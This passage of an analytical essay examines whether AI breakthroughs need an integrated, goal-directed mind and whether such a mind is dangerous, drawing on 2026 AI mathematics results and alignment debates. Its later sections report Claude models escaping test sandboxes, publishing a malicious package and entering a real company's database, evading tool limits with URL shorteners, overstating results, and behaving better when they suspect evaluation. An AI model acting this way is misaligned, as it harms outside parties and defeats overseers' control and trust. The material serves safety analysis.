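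The answer used theta lifts, standard constructions that turn one highly symmetric function, such as a modular form, into another. A chain of lifts can imitate multiplicity, with each lift acting like one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand.

Accounts differ slightly on who thought of the chain. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, says that Alpöge credits the whole idea to Claude. But in the passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that ideas from a simpler setting "led us" to look at chains of theta lifts, and that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. He says he guided the two of them to the right situation, and that Claude then far outpaced him.

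The project's timeline starts with OpenAI's release of 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge had recognised OpenAI's argument about Landau–Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. The central idea passed from one company's AI to a human mathematician and then to another company's AI in less than six weeks. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody had the whole route in mind at the start. But this was not decomposition either, because OpenAI had not prepared its result as a subtask, and Alpöge and Claude were both free to change any part of the plan.

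The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the best claim of any AI result of 2026 to be more than a minor reframing. The question *What plays the part of multiplicity?* is about how to describe the problem, and the rest of the argument depends on the answer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first, which is the only hard one, uses arithmetic, including the chains of lifts, to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses analysis to show that a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push those sums over the limit. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the zeros are symmetric about the line.

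The proof also shows the value of having broad knowledge in one place. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of that work. Hardly any human could apply all of it to one question, whereas every copy of Claude starts out knowing much of it. Even a subagent that sees one page of a project knows more fields of mathematics than its human overseer, so an AI can have broad knowledge without a view of the whole problem, which is seldom true of people.

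### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 175,187 files of Lean code totaling about 17 million lines. Lean is a formal language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the proof was correct. Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge didn't publish it. Maier noted in the days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end.

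The proof's length turned out to be a poor measure of the depth of its ideas. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it uses, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting unused code, but could remove only about 8%. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, then rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, while proving the same theorems.

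Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the short version passed every check on 26 November. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, at 265 pages, reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality and that inequality to 13 further statements. The guide does not yet prove any of the 13 outright.

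A Lean file is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but it shows little about how anyone found it. It leaves out the wrong turns and may not follow the argument its makers had in mind. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. People who want to know whether Claude reframed the Riemann hypothesis will learn more from its conversations with Alpöge than from the 17 million lines of Lean code.

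### When the frame came first

Two other projects in 2026 each followed a known proof. In August, a team of Claude agents took eleven days to write the first complete computer-checkable version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents divided the work into "cards", each of which held the statement of one theorem and, once an agent had found it, the proof. The cards formed a tree with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. Some agents wrote statements, others checked that the statements were true, and others proved them, all at the same time. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, or nearly 2,700 for each day of the run. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes commented on priorities, but contributed no mathematics.

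Checking the statements before anyone tried to prove them caught several false ones. Agents also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's claim about the coefficients of certain functions was wrong, and the second agent dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that another had expected to take days and found that, as stated, it depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

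Small changes of representation happened within single subtasks. One agent had to classify certain objects on a shape made of two lines joined at several points, and it got stuck using a geometric method. It switched to algebra and described each object as one piece for each line, plus a rule for matching the pieces where the lines meet. A known theorem then gave the answer. This was a reframing, though it used familiar tools.

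The agents proved the part they needed from Barry Mazur's work, an important part of the proof, before working out which of his published arguments they had followed. About five hours after they finished it, following a remark by a human reviewer, one agent reread the finished statements and concluded that they had used his 1977 argument, not the better-known one from 1978. At this scale, a group can assemble a long argument before anyone has an accurate overall description of it.

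However, the agents had much more shared context than the isolated workers of factored cognition. They had a shared plan, could see which cards others had proved, and knew what the project was for. When one key theorem was proved on the fifth day, three agents noted it within 25 seconds of one another. Most importantly, they already had a route to follow, because the argument followed a published account of Wiles's proof and the opening steps followed a blueprint that mathematicians at Imperial College London had prepared.

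The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Lean also guards against the kind of gap that the human proof once had, because the final theorem cannot pass its check while any case is missing.

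These two projects support the view that people and machines can share work once somebody has come up with the conceptual frame. They don't show whether the agents could have thought of connecting Fermat's equation to modular forms, because the agents never had to.

### The leap and the training method

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy argued in January 2026 that language models cannot make that kind of step, a leap to new axioms. Einstein described the leap in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. He drew a theory's axioms above the facts of experience and explained that only intuition, not logic, leads from the facts to the axioms. Once physicists have the axioms, they can deduce consequences and compare them with experience.

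Mathematicians reframe problems with new definitions and new connections, and seldom need new axioms. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which seems to support his view, but almost any theorem that Grothendieck proved would rest on the same axioms. The absence of new axioms is therefore not evidence that an AI has only searched within an existing description.

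Physics is different. When Einstein gave up the ether, he was changing a claim about the world, and he had no exact statement to prove and no program to check whether he had succeeded. None of the proofs of 2026 tests whether an AI could do this, so they don't refute Zahavy's main claim. They do make it harder to argue that language models can only repeat what they have read. Einstein also relied on existing mathematics, Riemann's geometry, so the presence of theta lifts in the training data would not by itself show that a model was only repeating.

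Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to testing invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

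This task had no theorem to prove, but it did have a clear measure of success, so the models didn't fail for lack of one. Some of the difficulty must lie in applying the new idea, because Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew of the human method, and they did better but didn't fully solve the task. A better training method also needn't involve a reframing. And by the time Epoch AI published its results, the models that failed were no longer the newest.

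### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026, before the results on the zeta function's zeros by OpenAI and Alpöge. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said that mathematicians' real goal is understanding, and that solving these problems is only a proxy for it.

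Both sides can cite the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, disagrees. It argues that a proof once depended on its author's understanding but no longer does, and that mathematicians can start reading: "Now the work on RH can begin." *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, goes further than the medallists and defines a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, which means that AI has not proved the hypothesis by that definition.

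Someone could defend premise 2, that breakthroughs come from reframing, in the same way, by defining a breakthrough as a new understanding. Under that definition, 17 million lines that nobody can explain don't amount to a breakthrough, but the premise is then saved only by definition. Researchers who wanted a method for controlling AI would be glad to have one that worked, even if it gave them no new understanding.

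The laboratory would still need a way to check that the method worked, and here the difference between solving and understanding does matter. Lean's library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge and Claude started, so a program could check that they had proved exactly that statement, and mathematicians could read the definition to confirm that it meant what it should. Nobody has written a definition of a safe AI that a program could use in this way. To write one, somebody would first have to understand the problem well enough to decide what the definition should say.

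### Which form of the premise survives

The quasi-Riemann proof is a counterexample to the strongest version of premise 2, which holds that breakthroughs require concepts that nobody has yet. Experts had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics up to then.

A defender might reply that AI has solved only the problems that didn't need new concepts. This suspicion was reasonable while companies could choose among hundreds of open problems and publish their successes. Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of dangerously capable AI. He expects the methods used on it to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". This prediction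 places the limit of AI at what people can test, which differs from the limit in premise 2.

On a more modest version, solvers usually have to change how they describe a problem, but may do so using familiar materials. The results of 2026 are compatible with this. The search for something to replace multiplicity supports it, and the step that Anthropic singled out in August supports it a little. But neither example is strong evidence until somebody compares them with results that AI systems reached by search alone. OpenAI's other 375 results would be a good place to look for those.

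The proofs of 2026 do not weaken the version of the claim that concerns problems nobody has yet stated exactly. Each proof started from a statement that humans had written, in most cases decades earlier, and a checker or an expert confirmed the result. Black had no such statement to work from when he studied heat, and neither did Einstein when he studied time. If making advanced AI safe is a problem of this kind, the year's mathematics gives little indication of whether an AI could solve it.

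None of these projects is a counterexample to premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks. The work divided most cleanly in the Fermat and classification projects, where the frame came from people. In the two projects where a new frame may have appeared, one participant could see the results as they came in and change direction. In one it was the run coordinating 60 subagents, and in the other it was Alpöge, talking to Claude. Those two projects may have been organised that way only for convenience, and nobody has yet tried to prove a theorem of this importance with workers who don't know what the theorem is.

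## Whether an integrated mind must pursue goals

Suppose that breakthroughs do need an integrated mind, meaning one continuing line of thought that can change any part of the work. Premise 4 is that such a mind must pursue goals. Gillen and Barnett argued for this from the unforeseeable obstacles in projects like curing cancer. A second argument starts from the thinking itself, so it would apply even to a mathematician who never leaves her desk:

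1. Finding a new frame takes a long search, because most candidates fail.
2. During a long search, a thinker has to keep choosing what to think about next.
3. Good thinkers choose the thoughts they expect to contribute most to the answer.
4. Choosing steps for their expected contribution to an outcome is planning.

Choosing well matters because the possibilities multiply. A thinker who has ten ideas at each of six steps faces a million lines of thought. If she can tell each time which two of the ten are promising, she faces only 64.

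The argument comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in online discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Ngo considered mathematics much closer to recognising patterns than running a company is. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove small theorems on the way to large ones. He thought someone might build a mathematician out of a pattern-matcher like GPT-3, but that it would still need an outer program to direct the search. He compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves.

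Yudkowsky counts many things as this kind of search. A cat can start from different places and still catch the mouse, so something in the cat must be finding movements that end with a caught mouse. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, seems only to recognise things. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that no animal consists only of a visual cortex.

### What "goal" can mean

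The word "goal" covers at least three things, which are easy to tell apart in someone doing a newspaper crossword:

- Steering her own thoughts: she tries 7 across first because its letters will help with four other clues.
- Aiming at a correct answer: she keeps only words that fit both the clue and the grid.
- Aiming at a state of the world: she wants to win the newspaper's prize.

Only the prize gives her a reason to interfere with anyone else, for example by hiding the newspaper from her brother.

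The four steps make a good case that an integrated mind must steer its own thoughts. They make a fairly good case that it must also aim at a correct answer, because nobody can judge a thought's contribution without some idea of what an answer would look like. They don't show that it must aim to bring about a particular state of the world, since someone can skillfully fill in the whole grid and never send it in.

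However, a mind that aims at a correct answer could start to act on the world if that were a shortcut. The crossword solver might look up tomorrow's solution or ask for more time. A chess program never bribes its opponent, because it searches only through legal moves. An AI that can run commands on an internet-connected computer can take many more kinds of action. Whether it acts on the world to find an answer depends partly on which actions its developers make available.

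### From answers to the world

Yudkowsky doubted that such boundaries would hold. Ngo asked him to imagine a planner that takes a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, writes down a plan, and does nothing else. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system makes sense and might be somewhat safer. But he said it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being a dangerous agent, because someone could give it a description of the real world and connect its output to a machine without changing anything inside it.

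In his view, the danger comes from how hard the work is. He could write a perfectly safe program that outputs a plan for saving the world, because it would only print an instruction to Richard to go and save it. But to find a plan that people could not have thought of themselves, a system has to understand a great deal about reality.

He also expected the skills to overlap. Developers who train an AI to drive red cars will get one that can drive blue cars, whether they want it or not. Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems, doing science and gaining power over people have more in common than they seem to, and that people who don't know what these skills share will underestimate the overlap. Humans, for example, design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for it.

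Ngo suspected the opposite mistake, that people who don't know how various abilities work tend to treat them as one ability. Abilities that go together in humans may occur separately in machines. Evolution shaped human brains very little for science and a good deal for competing with other humans. An AI that learns only to answer questions might never acquire long-term memory or a picture of itself, because neither would have helped it in training. The later write-up *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected.

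The two agreed more about mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky said that an AI might well become superhuman at proving formal theorems without being agentic, and that he would drop everything to work on such an AI if a machine-readable proof could save the world. He thought science was harder to separate from agency, for three reasons. People, rather than a program, have to judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. And it may have to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. He thought an AI that only studies observations it did nothing to bring about would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less dangerous than one that designs experiments.

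Yudkowsky's position is also weaker than premise 4 in one respect. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about which designs are easiest to reach and therefore likely to come first. On his account, premise 4 should be that an integrated mind will probably pursue goals unless somebody works out how to prevent it.

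The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 partly fit his picture, because they were general models that could also write software and hold conversations, and nobody had to build a narrow theorem-proving machine first. But their developers trained them for these jobs because customers wanted all of them done, so the results don't show that skill at mathematics brings the other skills with it.

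### Searching without an objective

A surprising experiment is evidence against the third step, that good thinkers choose thoughts for their expected contribution to the answer. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. The program tests each network, breeds from those with the highest scores, and makes random changes to the offspring. In the ordinary version, a robot scores higher the closer it finishes to a target. In the other version, called novelty search, a robot scores higher for finishing where others haven't, and the target doesn't affect its score.

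The novelty score is the average squared distance from a robot's finishing point to the nearest recorded finishing points. If the three nearest are 1, 2 and 4 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that scored robots at random.

| Maze | Scoring closeness to the target | Scoring novelty | Scoring at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded, after 56,334 robots on average | 40 of 40, after 18,274 robots on average | 21 of 40 |
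| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the target, and a robot has to move away from the target to get around them. Scoring robots by how close they get to the target therefore rewards them for getting stuck. Apparent progress misleads people working on the nine-dot problem in the same way. Lehman and Stanley's own example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

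If discoveries are like the hard maze, a mind that always does what seems to bring it closer to the answer may be poorly suited to making them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as objectives become more ambitious, because measured progress becomes a less reliable guide to where to go.

But much of the success came from choices people made. They counted two robots as different if the robots finished in different places, which is what matters in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley instead counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the target, 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The outer walls also mattered, because without them a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then did little better than the ordinary version. A scientist looking for a new theory has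 no such boundary, because there are endlessly many new theories and nearly all are worthless.

Novelty search also has a goal of its own, since it uses a score to pick what to try next and works to raise that score, which is a simple form of steering. The third step concerns *expected* contribution, not visible progress. Someone who understands the finger trap pushes her fingers together because she expects it to help. A good planner who suspected dead ends would explore unfamiliar places on purpose.

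The experiment does weaken the claim that a search must aim at the correct answer throughout. The program compared each robot with the target only to determine when to stop. A searcher could therefore produce new things without knowing what they were for, while somebody else recognised the useful ones. Woolley and Stanley tried a version of this in which a person looked at how a population of robots behaved in a deceptive maze and selected whatever seemed interesting. In that arrangement the person judges what is worth pursuing, and that judgement may be most of the work of solving a hard scientific problem.

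### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) accepts that science takes intelligence but denies that it takes an agent. The paper argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it is intelligent, able to act in the world and goal-directed. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that is highly intelligent but has very little ability to act and is not goal-directed.

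The system would have two parts. One would suggest theories that could explain a fixed body of data and work out how probable each one is. The other would use those theories to answer questions about how likely something is under given conditions. Each question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. It would also remember nothing from one question to the next.

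The system could still help choose experiments by calculating how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty. Suppose four theories are equally likely. Identifying the right one takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits of information. An experiment that separates the theories two against two gives one bit, and one that separates a single theory from the other three gives 0.81 bits on average. An experiment gives no information if all four theories predict the same result. People would carry out the chosen experiment and add its result to the data.

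But a system that picks experiments this way chooses them for their expected contribution to an outcome, reducing uncertainty. That is planning by the definition in the fourth step, even if a person does all the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues warn that the system must not find ways to tamper with the sources of its information, and they propose that it reason about an imaginary world that its own computations cannot affect. They also concede that asking it for plans of action could bring some risks back, and that anyone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers into its next question.

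This last concession is important for premise 4, because a system that forgets everything between questions is not an integrated mind. In the proposed arrangement, the continuity of thought comes from the human scientists and their growing body of data. A laboratory might find this good enough, but it might also find the humans slow and be tempted to remove them from the process.

Choosing which hypotheses to pursue raises a similar problem, because no computer can examine every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues would have a neural network learn to suggest probable theories directly, which moves much of the search into training. That seems reasonable for theories that resemble those it was trained on. For a theory as unfamiliar as special relativity was in 1904, the system may have to develop a poor first version for some time before it can tell whether the idea is any good, so it has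 to choose which poor versions to keep working on.

Even so, this brings back only the steering of thoughts. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect no hidden aims beyond that. The system favours short theories, so ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agent would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. Plotting would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. These are good reasons to expect no useless agent inside the system, but they work less well against planning machinery that improves predictions enough to make up for its extra instructions and computing power. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2021, when he said training might stumble on an active scientist because it was a simple solution. Bengio and colleagues' proposal is a research plan, so it can't yet be checked against a discovery.

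### Services that finish

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then a researcher at Oxford, disputes the assumption that general ability must belong to a single agent. He argues that people picture advanced AI as a mind pursuing its own ends because they started from an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes thinking about services instead. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation program, for example, finishes a page and stops, without seeking more to translate.

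A large enough collection of services could do nearly everything a general agent could. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes agents as useful products that such a collection can supply, and says the collection is not itself an agent. A later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, includes AI research among the possible services.

Reframing is hard to fit into the usual way of making a service. According to the Alignment Forum's account, researchers consider a problem, define a search space, formulate an objective and then have a computer optimise for it. Reframing changes the search space, so on this account the researchers have already done it before the service exists. Drexler could reply that proposing search spaces can be a service too. But then some service has to plan, by comparing the proposals, deciding which to develop and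 calling on other services to develop them.

An integrated mind could still be a bounded planner. A service that spends an hour choosing the next question and then shuts down steers thoughts, but nothing in it lasts long enough to pursue a distant aim. Yudkowsky included limits like this among the sensible precautions, though he didn't think such precautions were enough, even together. An AI could get around a limit on memory if earlier events left traces in the material it reads. An AI's abilities can also extend beyond its training. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model whose developers trained it on stretches of text about 380 words or word-pieces long, by his recollection, and found that it could handle about 4,000.

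### "Keep going"

The zeta-function run of August 2026 is a useful test of whether the drive to pursue a goal must come from the mind doing the work, because Jarred Sumner, the person in charge, could not have steered the mathematics. He let Claude choose the approach. According to Anthropic, he mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

Claude describes the start of the second attempt in an appendix to the resulting paper. Sumner asked for a leap of faith. Claude answered that its surviving ideas proved nothing new and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". When Sumner pressed further, Claude agreed to work at full strength as long as it could report honestly on whatever survived, even if nothing did.

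Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reports that later that day, Sumner asked for more ideas and directions. Claude listed seven, launched four of them and offered to start the rest if he asked. For one of them, it told a subagent to limit the number of zeros off the critical line by bounding a certain quantity. After about fifty minutes, the subagent concluded that this approach would yield nothing, because the quantity was zero wherever anyone could compute it. An hour and a half later, it noticed that counting the opposite quantity seemed to put at least half of the zeros on the line.

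So subagents did more than check other people's ideas. This one worked for over three and a half hours without a message from any person, though its instructions named the larger aim and it had read the files of three earlier runs. This partly resembles the hard maze, because Claude had not set out to raise the known share of zeros on the line. But the subagent needed to know what mathematicians cared about to see that its failed calculation had a valuable counterpart.

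Sumner then asked whether the figure could go higher, and another subagent found the step that raised it to two thirds. Claude decided on its own to stop after ten independent reviews, because it judged that more checking by copies of itself would add nothing and that the result needed a human number theorist.

The person who wanted the Riemann hypothesis solved could not have taken any of the mathematical steps, and the AI that took them had been ready to report failure. This is some evidence that a system can do original research without a lasting aim of its own to do so. It also fits Drexler's picture fairly well, since the subagent that found the first result had one task, wrote one report and finished.

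Nobody ran the same session without the encouragement, so we don't know how much difference it made. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical because its training had taught it how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, Sumner's messages may have raised its estimate of its chances rather than given it a drive it lacked. Someone who gives up on a goal because it seems impossible can still want it. And once Claude had agreed to try, it coordinated the work for a day and a half, which takes a good deal of persistence.

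Sumner's part was also the easy part to replace. A few lines of code could send "keep going" every hour, much as one command could turn Yudkowsky's hypothetical planner into an agent. No such program could have chosen among Claude's seven directions or noticed that the subagent should count the opposite quantity. The decisions that direct the research have to be made where the research is done, but the reason for doing it can come from outside. That separation protects people only while someone outside still decides whether to send the next message.

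## Whether a mind able to make breakthroughs is dangerous

Premise 5 is that a mind good enough at pursuing goals to make breakthroughs is dangerous. The usual argument for it starts from what a solver of any hard problem has reason to want, and doesn't involve malice.

According to the instrumental argument, an AI that chooses actions only for their contribution to a goal has a reason to get more computing power and time, and to prevent interruptions, even if it doesn't enjoy owning computers or fear being switched off. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI 100 hours on one computer to look for a proof, and each hour brings an independent 1% chance of finding it. The AI has a 63% chance of success. A second computer, or another 100 hours, would raise that to 87%, while being switched off halfway through would lower it to 39%. The same arithmetic would apply if the AI were looking for a cancer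 drug or a way to cheat at poker.

An AI with a reason to want a second computer isn't necessarily a threat, since the easiest way to get one is usually to ask, and the laboratory can refuse. The AI would do harm only if it treated actions in the world, as well as lemmas and calculations, as possible steps towards the proof, had an opportunity, such as a password left in a file, and cared too little about whatever it would damage. Stealing computing time would raise its chance of success by about 23 percentage points. An AI that would rather lose the proof than steal would forgo that gain, but one that gave theft no weight would steal even if the gain were only one point.

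Being able to reframe problems doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, but a mind that is good at finding new approaches may also be good at finding opportunities.

### Scientists as a counterexample

Many human scientists were integrated minds, and few were dangerous. They felt the instrumental pressures too. Wiles worked in secret to avoid interruptions, and Einstein hurried to finish before Hilbert, but neither stole money to fund his work.

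Some discoverers have done terrible things. The chemist Fritz Haber, who worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, directed Germany's first large chlorine gas attack in 1915. His knowledge of chemistry enabled him to do this, but patriotism and the war motivated him.

Defenders of the premise can reply that scientists had human motives and limited power. Wiles presumably cared about his family and reputation, and wanted to stay out of prison. An AI has only the motives that its training happens to produce. Wiles also had one body, needed sleep and couldn't copy himself.

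The point about motives contradicts the premise as stated, because if the right motives can make a discoverer safe, the ability to make breakthroughs doesn't by itself make a mind dangerous. The danger depends on whether developers can give an AI motives that restrain it equally well. They may fail, but the danger would then come from how the AI was trained.

The point about power is stronger. Wiles's skill at number theory gave him no power over anyone, whereas a single AI model can be good at both physics and breaking into computers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits the model with solving two open problems about black holes, one of which required a calculation that had been too laborious for physicists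 to finish in 2003. The model also rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test. A laboratory that wants the model only for physics also gets its skill at breaking into computers, and has to guard against it.

### How AI models behaved in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model was told to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

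The worst incident closely fits the instrumental argument. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy the phone number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model kept the outcome fixed and worked around each obstacle, an ability Gillen and Barnett had described in the abstract.

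Anthropic blamed recklessness, and also biased reasoning, because Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described a similar pattern, in which the model had no dangerous lasting goals but was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

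These incidents support part of premise 5. A hard task can be enough to make a model start looking for money and accounts, even if it has no ambitions of its own. The incidents don't support the idea that such a model will go on to seek power after the task is over.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So besides misunderstanding its situation, the model gave too little weight to the harm. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

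Milder cases also came up outside security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes examples of Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

### Whether more capable models are worse

In Anthropic's tests, more capable models have mostly behaved better than their predecessors, which suggests that danger does not come with ability. Several of these tests use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. In November Anthropic reported how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec's coverage.

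*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weak sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports how often models used outside resources without a reasonable justification.

| What the test counted | Mythos 5 | Later models |
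|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful acts in a simulated hacking exercise | 82% | 33% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Attempts to break out of a simulated sandbox | 59% | 0% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Unjustified use of outside resources in Siren | 25.8% | 12.7% (Mythos 5.1), at most 1.6% (Mythos 5.2) |

The numbers depend heavily on the test. In one sandbox test, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, but it misused outside resources in about one in eight Siren scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, although they seldom misused what they found. All four rows still show a large improvement, and the newest model is very capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in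 30 hours, a job that had taken a team of agents eleven days in August.

Mythos 5's own training allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic took a half-trained version of the model and continued training it with more exercises about respecting limits. In some of them, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version, averaged about 4.1.

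Anthropic had left such exercises out of Mythos 5 partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. That worry bears on premise 5, because a discoverer has to persist when a problem looks hopeless. Claude's zeta-function result, for example, came after 650 failed ideas. If the only way to make a model respect limits were to make it give up easily, safety would conflict with breakthroughs. Anthropic now thinks that the exercises were not particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake. So a model may be able to learn not to keep trying to get around limits and still persist with a line of thought. Nobody has yet published a test of whether this training makes a model worse at finding new frames.

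Another weakness of the newest results is that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's reviewers found signs of such awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

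Some outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task on which they were known to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the top of the prompt that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it gives a reason to think that part of the improvement in the table could be better behaviour under observation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in the new model is low.

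### Conduct during the mathematical research

These tests provide little evidence about how a model behaves while it is making a discovery, and there is little other public evidence. In Anthropic's accounts of the zeta-function run, Claude was willing to report failure and to stop on its own. The model could run commands and download papers, so it had some opportunity to misbehave, but no account of the run mentions a break-in or a stolen password. The evidence for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is mainly the finished code and Alpöge's description of who had which idea.

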